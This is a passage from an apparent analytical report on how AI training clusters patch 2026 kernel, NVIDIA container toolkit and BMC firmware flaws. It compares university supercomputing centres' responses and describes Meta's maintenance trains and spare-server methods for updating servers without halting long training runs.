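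Together AI also added alarms for unexpected use of the component, because an attack through Copy Fail changes programs in memory but not on disk. A check of installed programs, such as EPFL's, could therefore miss an attack in progress, though it might catch something the attacker installed afterwards.

Harvard could not have copied the company's method because its cluster runs Rocky Linux. Red Hat and its relatives compile the component into the kernel, so operators cannot unload it. The developers of HTCondor, a system for distributing jobs across many computers, told operators of Debian-type systems to unload the component, and operators of Red Hat-type systems to block it with a startup setting and reboot. UT HPC Center, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, published one mitigation and later told its users it had discovered that the mitigation did not work on machines running Red Hat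 or SUSE. Whether a centre had to kill its jobs on 30 April therefore depended partly on which operating system it had chosen years earlier.

Red Hat systems also had a workaround. CERN's security team wrote a filter, a small program that an operator loads into the running kernel to block the dangerous calls. The European Grid Infrastructure listed it as an alternative to the startup setting, but operators who had to decide on 30 April may not have known about it.

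Live patching repairs the flaw while the kernel runs, whereas blocking a component leaves the flaw in place. It loads a corrected version of the faulty function and redirects every call to it, so jobs continue without a restart. It works best when a patch changes only what a function does. If the patch also changes how the kernel arranges its data in memory, the new function may misread data that the old one left there.

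The fix for Copy Fail did change such an arrangement, and rfxn warned that this would make live patches for Red Hat-type kernels hard to build. Yourwebhoster.eu's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) reports that KernelCare, a commercial live-patching service, had nevertheless released them for AlmaLinux 9, Rocky Linux 9 and several other systems by 2 May. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, also covered the flaw in its Livepatch service, according to an Ubuntu notice. For a centre running AlmaLinux, the live patch came a day after the ordinary one but allowed jobs to keep running.

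A developer that builds its own kernels, as some large operators do, would have to make its own live patches, since each patch fits only particular kernel versions. Live patching also doesn't update GPU drivers or the firmware of chips, network cards or BMCs. A server that restarts will load the old kernel unless someone has also installed the new one. Within those limits, live patching could fix many kernel flaws without ending a training run. But the operator would be inserting new code into thousands of running kernels, and a mistake in that code could stop the run anyway.

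### The flaws that followed

UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries, starting with Copy Fail and running to early July, and all nine had public exploit code. An operator who restarted a training run for each would have stopped it about nine times in ten weeks. Not every flaw matters to every cluster, because several were in optional components that an operator can leave switched off. Together AI chose to leave Copy Fail's component off even after patching.

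Berkeley Lab (2026) warned its staff that exploits for the next flaw, Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284), had appeared on 7 May and that there were no official patches. The vulnerable components mostly served certain kinds of encrypted networking and an uncommon file system, so they were easy to disable on most servers. On 8 May, the University of Innsbruck closed logins to two clusters for about four hours while it mitigated the flaw. Its *LEO & LCC3* (2026) reports that no jobs were lost.

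The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich stopped its AI Systems, a cluster for machine learning, three times in less than three weeks. The first stop lasted eight hours (*Unscheduled Maintenance, 30 Apr 2026*, LRZ, 2026). The second lasted 16 hours (*AI Systems Resume Operations*, LRZ, 2026). It began late on 7 May, so it was probably a response to Dirty Frag. The third began on 15 May and lasted 98 hours (*Unscheduled Maintenance, 19 May 2026*, LRZ, 2026). LRZ closed the cluster for a total of 122 hours, more than a quarter of the time from the first stop to the end of the last.

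LRZ ended all running jobs each time, and users had to resubmit them. It applied only a mitigation during each stop and said it would schedule another maintenance period for the patches. An operator who stops before a patch exists may therefore have to stop twice for the same flaw. Innsbruck dealt with what was probably the same flaw as in LRZ's second stop without ending its jobs. Without knowing how the two clusters were set up, it is hard to say whether LRZ could have done the same.

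By 15 May, AlmaLinux was preparing its fourth set of patched kernels in about two weeks. The newest flaw, CVE-2026-46333, let an ordinary user read files reserved for root, such as the keys that identify a server. AlmaLinux (2026) fixed it in the same kernels as another recent flaw, Fragnesia, so one restart dealt with both. It also described a setting that blocked the known exploits without a restart, but called this "a workaround, not a fix" because attackers might find another way to exploit the flaw.

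The Ohio Supercomputer Center fixed a different kernel flaw, CVE-2026-23111, much more gradually. From 11 June it updated three clusters in stages, rebooting the login servers first and then each compute server when this would not disrupt any jobs. There were 29 servers left to reboot on 17 June (12, 11 and 6 in the three clusters) and none by 22 June. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026) told users to expect no effect on running jobs. Staff used the same reboots to install other updates, including a change of NVIDIA driver modules on two of the clusters.

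Ohio therefore needed up to eleven days, compared with less than one at Georgia Tech, but it lost no jobs. Its method depends on jobs being short. A developer with one long training run would have to pause it at a checkpoint instead.

The most likely cause of LRZ's one-day stop in February is a flaw outside the kernel, in MUNGE, the service that Slurm uses to check who is sending a command. On 12 February the centre halted several systems, including its supercomputer SuperMUC-NG, and cancelled running jobs. All the systems were back by 5 pm. LRZ's *Security maintenance Thursday 12. February* (2026) doesn't give the cause, but the MUNGE flaw had become public on 10 February. RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Security Update and Cluster Maintenance for Munge* (2026) announced maintenance for that flaw a day before LRZ's stop.

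The flaw could have exposed the secret key that MUNGE relies on. Wickberg (2026), who directs Slurm's development, wrote in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* that updating and restarting MUNGE was enough, and advised operators who did this promptly against changing the key. But a centre that feared someone already had the key would need a new one, and could not safely change it while the cluster was running. That could explain why LRZ stopped everything for what would otherwise have been a brief restart.

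Even the brief restart carried some risk. In *Restarting slurmd kills still-running jobs* (Griebel, 2026), an administrator reported that restarting MUNGE had crashed slurmd, Slurm's own program, on many servers. The jobs survived the crash, but Slurm cancelled them when the administrators restarted slurmd. Another administrator replied that the same update had gone smoothly on more than 5,000 servers with jobs running.

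### Why one centre took days and another weeks

In July, two German centres that ran the same operating system on many of their servers faced new kernel flaws at the same time. The two main flaws were Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242) and Januscape (CVE-2026-53359). Bad Epoll let an ordinary user become root on AlmaLinux 9 and 10. Januscape let a program inside a virtual machine take over its host server, and it affected AlmaLinux 8 as well as 9 and 10, according to Lukoshko (2026) in *Januscape and Bad Epoll*. Bad Epoll had no easy mitigation. The mistake was in the core of the kernel, so there was no optional component to switch off, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing among American research institutions.

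The national computing centre in Erlangen, NHR@FAU (2026), closed access on 8 July while trying to keep batch jobs running. It had planned to wait for the distributors' patches, but by late morning on 9 July its staff had built a patched kernel for AlmaLinux 9 themselves. Two of its clusters were accepting jobs again that evening, and nearly everything else was back by the evening of 10 July.

Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) took much longer. It shut down all its AlmaLinux 9 machines, which included every GPU server. Patched kernels were ready for testing on 8 July, but the centre also needed an "overdue" update of Lustre, its shared storage system, according to *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026). The next day TUHH learned that another flaw affected its remaining AlmaLinux 8 machines. All servers were available again on 20 July, at least twelve days after the shutdown.

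Part of Lustre runs inside the kernel on every server that uses the storage, so a new kernel can require a new build of Lustre. AlmaLinux had issued its May patches for version 9.7 of its system but issued its July patches for 9.8, which probably made the storage update unavoidable. TUHH's *HPC Back to Stable Operation* (2026) reported that in mid-August, after the servers had returned to service, storage on the AlmaLinux 9 machines was still limited, as it had been since the shutdown. Lustre's developers had not yet released an official version for Red Hat 9.8, and TUHH was building the software itself.

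TUHH had also closed its whole cluster in May, over what it counted as the third serious kernel flaw in three weeks. In *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026), it promised to bring the cluster back on 18 May. AlmaLinux released patches for the latest flaws on Saturday 16 May, and TUHH brought the cluster back that Monday. TUHH's GPU servers were therefore off twice between mid-May and 20 July, not for the full two months. *Most services are back online* (2026), also from TUHH, explains that the university's rooms of Linux PCs stayed closed after 18 May because Red Hat had not yet released the update they needed.

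The May and July flaws were similar, and kernel patches for both were ready within days. The long delay in July came from software attached to the kernel, and TUHH could have shortened it by keeping Lustre up to date. Erlangen's staff could build a kernel overnight, which not every small team can do, and they reported no trouble with storage. The leader would have enough people who can build kernels, but its cluster has even more software attached to each kernel than TUHH's, including drivers for the AI chips and network cards as well as storage software.

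Some of those attachments come from vendors that must approve changes. Singapore's national supercomputing centre, NSCC, applied Red Hat's recommended mitigation for CVE-2026-46333 to its ASPIRE 2A system on 17 May and planned a kernel upgrade for June. It applied the same setting to a second system, ASPIRE 2A+, as a precaution while it waited for NVIDIA's guidance. NSCC's *MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation* (2026) warned users that the setting could affect their debugging tools and MPI, the software that servers working on one job use to exchange data.

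## Incomplete and incompatible fixes for NVIDIA software

The kernel patches of 2026 mostly worked once operators installed them. Other patches fix only part of a flaw, and some updates break whatever depends on the old version. Both problems have occurred with software from NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, drivers and often the network cards of a typical training cluster.

### What the container toolkit does

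AI developers usually run their programs in containers, which normally cannot access the server's GPUs. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives each container access as it starts, by connecting the GPUs and making the matching driver files available inside. The toolkit does this with the server's privileges, before the container's restrictions are all in force, so a mistake can let a malicious container break out into the server.

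The cloud security company Wiz, which found two of the flaws described below, calls the toolkit the industry standard and notes that many AI platforms come with it installed. Cloud companies often run several customers' containers on one GPU server. A customer who escaped from a container could read the others' data and models or take over the machine. Wiz found that the flaw it discovered in 2024 exposed an entire cluster shared by several customers at some cloud companies.

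A frontier developer usually has whole servers to itself, but its engineers may still use container images that outsiders built. One malicious image would be enough for an attack, even on a server that nobody can reach from the internet.

### The incomplete patch

The 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a race condition. The toolkit checked a file and used it a moment later, and a malicious container could swap the file in between.

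| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | Wiz reports CVE-2024-0132 to NVIDIA |
| 26 September 2024 | NVIDIA releases a patch in version 1.16.2 |
| 12 February 2025 | NVIDIA publishes CVE-2025-23359, a way around that patch, which version 1.17.4 fixes |
| April 2025 | Trend Micro publishes its analysis of the incomplete patch |
| 17 May 2025 | Wiz reports another container escape, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest |
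| 15 July 2025 | NVIDIA publishes CVE-2025-23266, which version 1.17.8 fixes |

According to Wiz, NVIDIA's security team noticed that the September patch was incomplete, so Wiz held back the technical details until February. The security company Trend Micro found the same gap while reviewing the patch. It reported the gap on 11 February, a day before NVIDIA's announcement, according to a February 2025 advisory from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. The Hacker News pointed out that version 1.17.4 had already fixed the flaw when Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* appeared in April, though the article could easily have been mistaken for news of an unpatched flaw.

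An attacker could have studied the September patch, as Trend Micro did, and found the part of the flaw it left unfixed. An incomplete patch may therefore help a rival with weaker AI more than no patch would.

An operator who installed each patch on the day NVIDIA announced it would have waited this long for a complete fix after Wiz's first report:

25 days without a patch + 139 days with an incomplete one = 164 days

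The 139 days could be an overestimate, because NVIDIA may have released version 1.17.4 before it announced what the version fixed. An operator who installs every new release would then have been safe sooner than one who installs only security updates.

The May 2025 flaw added another 59 days, so this very diligent operator had a reported flaw without a complete fix for 223 of the 317 days from September 2024 to mid-July 2025, or 70% of the time. The toolkit was probably open to attack on the remaining days too, since Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* lists every version up to 1.17.7 as affected by the May flaw. There is little sign that attackers took advantage, and BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the May flaw in a real attack.

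Some operators avoided the first two flaws because they had set up the toolkit to connect GPUs through the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard method that bypasses the faulty code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* gives this as one reason the company's products were unaffected. CDI did not protect against the May flaw in toolkit versions before 1.17.5.

The February fix, version 1.17.4, also stopped the toolkit from automatically loading compatibility libraries. These libraries let a container built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run on an older driver. In a notice reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), NVIDIA warns that the change may affect some applications and offers a setting that restores the old behaviour but removes the protection. An engineer whose job fails after the update might well turn this setting on. The server would still show version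 1.17.4, so an operator who checked only the version number would not see that the protection was gone.

Operators who get the toolkit through a Linux distributor may wait longer for fixes. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) shows that Amazon passed on the July 2025 fix within two days. But Cybersecurity Help's *SUSE update for libnvidia-container* (2026) lists a 16 February 2026 update for the original 2024 flaw, almost 17 months after NVIDIA's patch. SUSE may have fixed some of its other products earlier.

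### NVIDIA's bulletins of 2026

In May 2026 NVIDIA patched CVE-2026-24187, a flaw in which its Linux GPU driver keeps using memory it has already released. On 1 July it disclosed another race condition in the container toolkit, with a severity of 8.5 out of 10, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). It affected every version up to 1.19.0, including those that had fixed the earlier flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no mitigation, so Red Hat customers had to install the update. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) reports that NVIDIA released patches on 28 July for its network hardware and for software that monitors GPUs.

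Within three months, operators had to update the driver, the toolkit, the network hardware and the monitoring software while dealing with the kernel flaws of that spring and summer. Delaying most of these updates until the end of a long training run would have left a published flaw open for weeks.

It isn't always clear who is responsible for helping the operator. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company that maintains a financial firm's Dell GPU servers wrote that Dell had referred it to NVIDIA, with which it had no support contract. The company asked whether it had to patch, since the servers had no outside connection and an attacker would already need to be on the machine. The leader would surely have a support contract, but it would have the same question about an isolated cluster. Isolation makes such a flaw harder to reach,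 though an employee or a malicious package could still bring an attack inside.

### How an upgrade broke networking in Ohio

On 12 May 2026, the Ohio Supercomputer Center upgraded to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 during planned downtime. Afterwards, programs that used GPU-initiated networking could fail. Normally, a server's main processor controls when the network card sends data. With GPU-initiated networking, the GPU does this itself, which saves a step each time GPUs exchange results.

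To make this possible, the GPU driver has to give the GPU access to a small area of the network card's memory. NVIDIA's proprietary driver relied on a kernel function to find that area. OSC's *cuMemHostRegister Fails with CUDA_ERROR_INVALID_VALUE on RHEL 9.6* reports that newer kernels have removed the function or are phasing it out. Its replacements are available only to code under the GPL, the open-source licence that covers the kernel. The proprietary driver cannot use them, which left it incompatible with the new kernel.

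The centre decided to move two clusters to NVIDIA's open-source driver modules, which can use the replacements, and began testing them. It probably switched during its rolling reboot in June, when staff changed the driver modules on two clusters. If so, the affected programs had trouble for at least a month.

A university can tolerate this for a while if most of its jobs don't need the feature. But a developer whose training code depends on GPU-initiated networking could not have moved its run to the new kernel and would have had to stay on the old version of the operating system, which distributors eventually stop patching.

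Ties between versions can turn one patch into several. Suppose the leader needs a kernel patch that exists only for a newer version of its operating system. The new kernel requires a different GPU driver, and that driver requires newer chip firmware. The storage software has to match the kernel as well, which is what kept Hamburg University of Technology's storage limited for weeks. Finally, some containers may need the compatibility libraries that the patched toolkit no longer loads. The leader now has five changes to test. If each has a 90% chance of working at the first attempt, and the chances are independent, all five will work together with a probability of only

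0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Open-source driver modules remove one of these ties. An operator can also read them, adapt them to a new kernel and fix flaws in them without waiting for NVIDIA. But only the part of the driver that runs inside the kernel is open, and the CUDA libraries and the chips' firmware are still closed.

### Flaws in server management firmware

American Megatrends (AMI) sells MegaRAC, firmware for the BMCs that administrators use to control servers remotely, to more than a dozen manufacturers. In late 2024 the security company Eclypsium found a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that let attackers take control of a BMC without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that attackers could then install malware beneath the operating system, damage the hardware, or make servers restart endlessly until someone intervenes in person. A saboteur could use endless restarts to stop a training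 run without knowing how it works.

AMI released a patch on 11 March 2025, but server makers first had to build it into their own firmware. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) reports that HPE took 9 days to do this for the Cray XD670, a server used for AI, while Lenovo took 37. The Hacker News (2025) had written earlier that Lenovo had released its updates. Lenovo may have published only a warning by then, since SecurityWeek mentioned advisories from the company in March. Patches for four Asus motherboards were dated March but seem to have appeared only in late April.

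On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's patch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until 16 July to act, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*. Operators whose server makers passed on the patch quickly could have been safe three months earlier, while those with slower makers had to rely on mitigations.

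Eclypsium had found the flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar flaw from 2023. At first it was unclear whether that fix was incomplete or the new flaw was separate.

Supermicro, which makes servers and motherboards, needed three attempts to repair a different BMC flaw. Its BMCs are supposed to reject any firmware that the company has not signed, but in January 2025 it disclosed that an attacker could get around this check. A researcher at NVIDIA had reported the problem, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Binarly then bypassed the first patch. Supermicro released new patches, which Binarly also bypassed. For one motherboard, the second patch removed checks that the first had added.

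Working patches followed in January 2026. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) considers the problem fixed after more than a year, with two reservations. Supermicro still signs its firmware with the same key, and on one of the motherboards the new checks run in a less protected part of the BMC, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

This flaw is harder to exploit than AMI's because the attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC. A successful attacker would keep control after a complete reinstallation of the server's operating system. Supermicro lists a separate firmware version for each affected motherboard, and sellers such as Thomas-Krenn pass the updates on to their customers. An operator who followed every instruction would have updated the same BMCs three times to remove this one flaw.

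More such repairs are coming. In August 2026 the security company runZero announced flaws in BMC products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI and others. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* leaves out the details while the makers work on fixes.

### What the leader can do without the vendor

The leader can repair open-source code itself. Wiz found the 2024 flaw by reading the toolkit's source code. A developer with strong AI could have done the same, patched its own copy immediately, and tested NVIDIA's September patch before relying on it. Trend Micro recommends that operators validate every patch they apply because this one failed. The leader's own patch might also be incomplete, and its engineers would have to maintain it through each new version of the toolkit until NVIDIA released an equivalent.

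Private repair is much harder for closed firmware. NVIDIA found 18 flaws in widely used BMC firmware without source code, by reverse-engineering a copy taken from a device. Strong AI would make that search easier, but a BMC that accepts only firmware signed by its maker will reject the leader's corrected version. OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, could give the leader more control if the leader's server makers support it. However, OpenBMC is also on runZero's list of affected products, so using it would not guarantee safety.

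Switching off a vulnerable feature is often the quickest response. For example, operators who couldn't install the July 2025 toolkit patch could disable the startup step that contained the flaw. This doesn't work when the training job needs the vulnerable software, and training on NVIDIA chips always needs the GPU driver.

A component that has to stay on can sometimes be isolated. runZero advises operators to keep BMCs off the internet and limit access to trusted addresses or a dedicated management network. Yet The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that researchers found 36,872 BMCs open to the internet. The leader would presumably isolate its BMCs better, but its administrators would still need access, and an attacker who takes over an administrator's computer can reach the BMCs too. runZero also warns that some of the new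 flaws may let attackers cross from one separated network to another.

Wiz recommends isolating containers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, because the 2024 flaw affected even gVisor, a Google tool that isolates containers more strictly. Virtual machines also have flaws, as Januscape showed in July. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists NVIDIA's software for sharing GPUs among virtual machines as affected by the May driver flaw. Network cards are even harder to isolate because the servers must constantly exchange results through them.

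As a very large customer, the leader could demand early access to fixes. Cloud companies had time to protect themselves before Wiz published the details of the toolkit flaw. Early access would probably have helped most with the AMI flaw, because the patch was finished weeks before some server makers released it. It would have helped less with the toolkit, because NVIDIA had no complete fix to share for at least part of those 139 days. Sharing fixes early also adds risk, because a trailing attacker could steal a fix from any company that receives it and learn about the flaw.

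If the leader designed its own chips, as Google does, it would control their drivers and firmware. Designing chips takes years, so it cannot help a training run already under way. The leader would also have to find and fix the flaws in its own designs, probably with less help from outside researchers, who have more reason to study products that thousands of companies use. It would still need BMCs, network equipment and a kernel. NVIDIA designs its own chips, yet Network World lists it among the users of AMI's BMC firmware.

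## How Meta updates a fleet of training servers

After a vendor delivers a working patch, the operator still has to install it on every server. The fullest public description of how a large AI developer does this is an engineering post that Meta published in June 2024. The post is old for this field and omits how long most steps take, but later papers by Meta's engineers provide many of those times.

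In 2024 Meta ran dozens of AI clusters and planned to reach 600,000 GPUs within a year. Hundreds of teams ran thousands of training jobs a day, from jobs that took a few minutes on one GPU to jobs that spanned thousands of servers. Keeping the fleet up to date required more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation on more than 50 components, with thousands of disruptive tasks on AI servers every day. Smaller operators can often update a whole cluster in one maintenance window, but Meta considered that too risky and impractical for a fleet so large and varied, so it has many updates in progress at once, each partway through the fleet.

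### Maintenance trains

Meta calls its method "maintenance trains". A train visits one maintenance domain at a time and repeats the same steps at each stop:

1. Take the domain's servers out of service.
2. Apply every pending update, so that one interruption serves for several patches.
3. Verify that the servers work properly and have the right versions.
4. Return them to service and move on to the next domain.

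After the last domain, the train starts again from the first. A new patch joins at the next domain the train reaches. Everything outside the current domain stays available. Meta guarantees how long a full cycle will take, but an update that is slow to install may need several cycles.

A program called OpsPlanner coordinates the work. It prevents conflicting operations on the same server and can keep a server out of service until it has the required updates. A server that was being repaired when the train passed can therefore get its patches before it returns to service.

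Servers in one cluster can run different versions of low-level software while a maintenance train is under way. Meta accepts this for components that take hours to install or need a reboot, but it requires the job's own software, including the CUDA library, to be identical on every server. If servers ran versions that calculate or exchange data differently, the job could crash or its results could be corrupted. The job's software runs in a container, which Meta can restart quickly on all servers at once.

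A flaw in the job's own software therefore needs only one restart of the job, while a flaw in firmware or the kernel has to wait for the maintenance train. Because the fleet mixes low-level versions, each new version also has to work alongside the old one. Meta checks this before a rollout, but such checks can miss problems. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by Meta engineers, describes a job on 8,000 GPUs that lost 30% of its performance in one data centre, where new network card firmware had different settings from the rest of the fleet. Correcting the settings recovered about 10%, and a faulty monitoring tool had caused the rest of the loss. The problem did not appear in smaller jobs, so a test on a few spare servers would have missed it.

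Some changes cannot go out gradually. A new CUDA version may need a new driver on every server first, so a security patch that depends on that version would have to wait until the driver had reached the last domain.

### How long a full cycle takes

If one visit follows another without a gap, the size of a domain determines how long the train takes to go round:

cycle time = length of one visit / share of the fleet in one domain

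Suppose each visit takes four hours and each domain holds 2% of the servers. The train then makes 50 stops, and a full cycle takes 200 hours, or a little over eight days. Doubling the domain size to 4% cuts the cycle to 100 hours but leaves twice as much capacity idle at any moment.

| Share of fleet in one domain | Stops | Full cycle | Idle at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 200 hours | 2% |
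| 4% | 25 | 100 hours | 4% |
| 10% | 10 | 40 hours | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 4 hours | 100% |

One cycle takes up the same amount of computing time in every row because each server is out for four hours. Small domains leave more capacity for other jobs and expose fewer servers to a bad patch before anyone notices, but large domains interrupt a big job less often. Meta worked with its AI teams to balance these effects, but its post doesn't include the size they chose.

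The cycle sets a minimum time for patching the whole fleet. If each domain holds 2% of the servers, a patch that an AI wrote in one minute would still take 200 hours to reach the last server. The average server would wait about half as long, but the cluster would remain vulnerable until the last one was patched, because an attacker can pick any unpatched server and one is enough to spoil the training run.

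Real update cycles are much longer. *PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the maintenance system for Meta's entire fleet of millions of servers, which has targets of 45 days for a new operating system and 90 days for new firmware. In 2025 Meta wrote that the hardware tests it runs during maintenance cover the fleet every 45 to 60 days, which suggests a similar update cycle. These figures include ordinary web servers. Meta's 2024 post mentions very strict targets for AI capacity, so its training clusters may be updated faster, but Meta has not published a separate figure for them.

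The last few servers take the longest to update. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a network card that Meta designed for its general-purpose servers. Trains alone needed about 60 days to bring new firmware to 90% of the cards and more than 120 days for the rest. Several servers share a chassis, and a train skipped the whole chassis if any of them was in repair.

Meta aims for 95% of scheduled upgrades to finish within their window, according to *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The older of the two scheduling methods the paper compares missed that target, with 6.6% of upgrades cancelled. At that rate, a patch for a cluster of 4,000 servers would leave 264 of them unpatched after the train had passed. This may be acceptable for a performance update, but if the patch fixes a security flaw,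 an attacker could still exploit the flaw on those servers.

### Automatic stops and emergency trains

Meta reserves some servers to cover for those in maintenance and others to cover for breakdowns. If either reserve runs out, the train stops automatically. If one update keeps failing, the system removes it from the train and continues with the others. New updates roll out in phases, so that only well-tested changes reach the whole fleet.

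These precautions can all delay a security patch. Many hardware failures at once may halt a train carrying an urgent fix, even though the fix is sound. In principle, an attacker who could crash enough servers could also stop the patching. Phases add time before the main cycle starts, so a week of trials would extend the 200 hours in the illustration to 368.

For urgent cases Meta has emergency trains. Its post says little more than that they exist, but an emergency train presumably carries only one patch, takes larger domains and doesn't wait for a regular slot. Ding and colleagues put kernel upgrades at often under 30 minutes, compared with one to two hours for firmware. With half-hour visits and 10% domains, a kernel patch could go round in

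10 × 0.5 = 5 hours

That does not include time for thorough testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the clusters used to train an AI model, says that every server returning from repair must pass an acceptance test lasting 2 to 2.5 hours. Requiring this longer test after a kernel patch would extend each half-hour visit to up to three hours and the five-hour cycle to up to 30.

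Skipping the test would be risky. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's tests identified 10.36% of the servers in its AI cloud as defective, often with faults that slow a job without crashing it. A compromise would be to run a short test on every server and the long one on a sample, or to run the long test later, once the flaw is fixed.

Gupta and colleagues' paper describes a second system their team built, which schedules upgrades for chosen servers without waiting for the regular train. It is the closest thing to an emergency train with measured results. The system first checks that the region has spare capacity, then drains only the servers that share a card. Used alongside the regular trains, it cut one rollout from two months to under four weeks.

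Even so, a critical fix took five weeks to reach 96% of the cards. The bug made the cards write data to the wrong place in a server's memory, silently corrupting it. Meta had already deployed a mitigation that made the stray writes harmless by taking the affected piece of memory out of use. The fix still had to go through testing and wait out two scheduled deployment freezes, when the company holds back changes. Meta seems to have had little reason to override the freezes with the mitigation in place.

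### One job that fills the cluster

Maintenance trains suit a fleet with thousands of separate jobs, because most jobs have nothing running in the domain that is out of service. But a job that fills a whole cluster has servers in every domain, so every stop affects it. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators cannot defer security patches and other maintenance until the end of training that lasts for weeks or months.

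Without spare servers, the job in the illustration with 2% domains would stop 50 times for four hours each, or 200 hours in total, compared with four hours for a single stop.

Spare servers make gradual updates practical. The operator patches the spares first and swaps them in for a group of working servers. It then patches that group, which becomes the next set of spares. The job loses only the time each swap takes.

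Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve. With the same share of spares and four hours per round, patching the spares and then the other 94% would take 17 rounds, or 68 hours, with a swap between rounds. An ordinary restart took 6.47 minutes for a job on 8,192 GPUs, so the 16 swaps would delay the job by about an hour and three-quarters in total.

TrainMover, the system their paper presents, makes planned swaps much faster. It prepares the replacement server in the background while training continues, and runs trial training steps on it using recorded data in place of live exchanges. At the end of a step, the departing server transfers its current state to the replacement, which takes its place. In tests with 1,024 GPUs, the job paused for around 20 seconds. Sixteen such pauses would total just over five minutes, if swapping hundreds of servers at once in a larger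 cluster took no longer.

Swapping in a new server removes the flaw but copies over the model's current state, including any changes an attacker has already made.

Operators also need spares to replace broken servers. An operator who sends all of them for patching has none left when a GPU fails. If breakdowns leave only 2% of the cluster free for maintenance, the update takes 200 hours again instead of 68. A leader that wants to patch quickly during a run therefore needs more spares than it would for hardware failures alone, and has to buy them before the run starts.

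Developers can also change the training method. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a design that divides a job into replicas, each training on part of the data. When a GPU fails, the system rebuilds only the replica that contains it while the others continue. The design is meant to handle failures, but an operator could presumably use it to update one replica at a time.

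If the job had 20 equal replicas and each took four hours to update, updating them one at a time would slow the job to 95% of its normal speed for 80 hours. This would lose as much work as stopping the whole job for four hours, and the last servers would stay vulnerable for longer. But a bad patch would affect only one replica at first, and the other 19 would keep training.

### How much of the delay an operator could override

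An operating system upgrade takes one to two hours on each server, a very small part of the 45 days (1,080 hours) that Meta targets for its fleet. If Meta upgraded one domain at a time without a break, at two hours each, the work would fill the full 45 days only if each domain held less than 0.2% of the fleet. Meta's domains may be small, but much of the time probably goes to rollout phases, limits on idle capacity and gaps in the schedule.

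Ding and colleagues found that upgrades used only 20–40% of their maintenance windows, because the scheduler assumed that every upgrade would take as long as the slowest. Software that predicted each upgrade's duration raised the share from 37.8% to 47.1% and completed 41% more upgrades.

Other limits are settings that can be changed. NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*, part of the manual for its server management software, explains how to cap the number of machines that update at once and restrict automatic reboots to certain hours. The sample configuration allows five machines at a time between 1 and 5 am. If each update took two hours, a cluster of 4,000 servers would need 400 nights. Those values are unsuitable for a large cluster, but they show how cautious settings can make the whole rollout slow even when each installation is short. According to Google Cloud's *Manage maintenance events with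 TPUs in All Capacity mode*, customers who rent TPU chips in that mode can start maintenance when they choose, on a single virtual machine or on everything they have reserved.

Some delays that look technical are also avoidable. Cloudflare's *How we reduced core unit boot time from hours to minutes* (2026) explains that firmware updates had made the company's core servers take four hours to reboot. Engineers found that the machines were waiting through unnecessary timeouts and cut the reboot time back to minutes.

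However, an operator cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. Gupta and colleagues report that serious firmware bugs in vendors' shared network cards took a median of 20 weeks to resolve. Even the quickest fixes went through 7 to 10 weeks of checks by the vendor, the server manufacturer and Meta. Meta needed about two weeks to test new firmware for the card it designed itself. It could fix critical bugs in that card's driver within days through live patches, because it had moved most of the card's functions from the firmware to the driver.

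Operators also cannot count on improvising a faster procedure during an emergency. When a firmware bug stopped some of Meta's new cards from starting servers over the network, the fix took six weeks when it should have taken one. The company had no defined way to build an urgent release, and engineers ran into problems with signing permissions and packaging. The normal upgrade process relied on the network start that was failing, and the maintenance system skipped affected machines because they were listed as under repair.

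The technical work of installing a working kernel patch on a well-prepared training cluster can probably be done in less than a day. Georgia Tech's response to Copy Fail, which took just under a day, is consistent with this. The rest of the delay is mostly due to policy, though much of that policy exists because hurried changes can themselves cause outages.

Overriding the policy once is also easier than overriding it every week. If AI keeps finding serious flaws, emergency trains would soon become the normal schedule, with little time to test anything. A regular train is better suited to large numbers of patches, because ten take no more cycles than one as long as they all fit into the visit. A leader that expects a steady flow of patches would therefore gain more from shortening its ordinary cycle, with more spares and quicker tests, than from declaring repeated emergencies.

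## What stopping cost the Llama 3 training run

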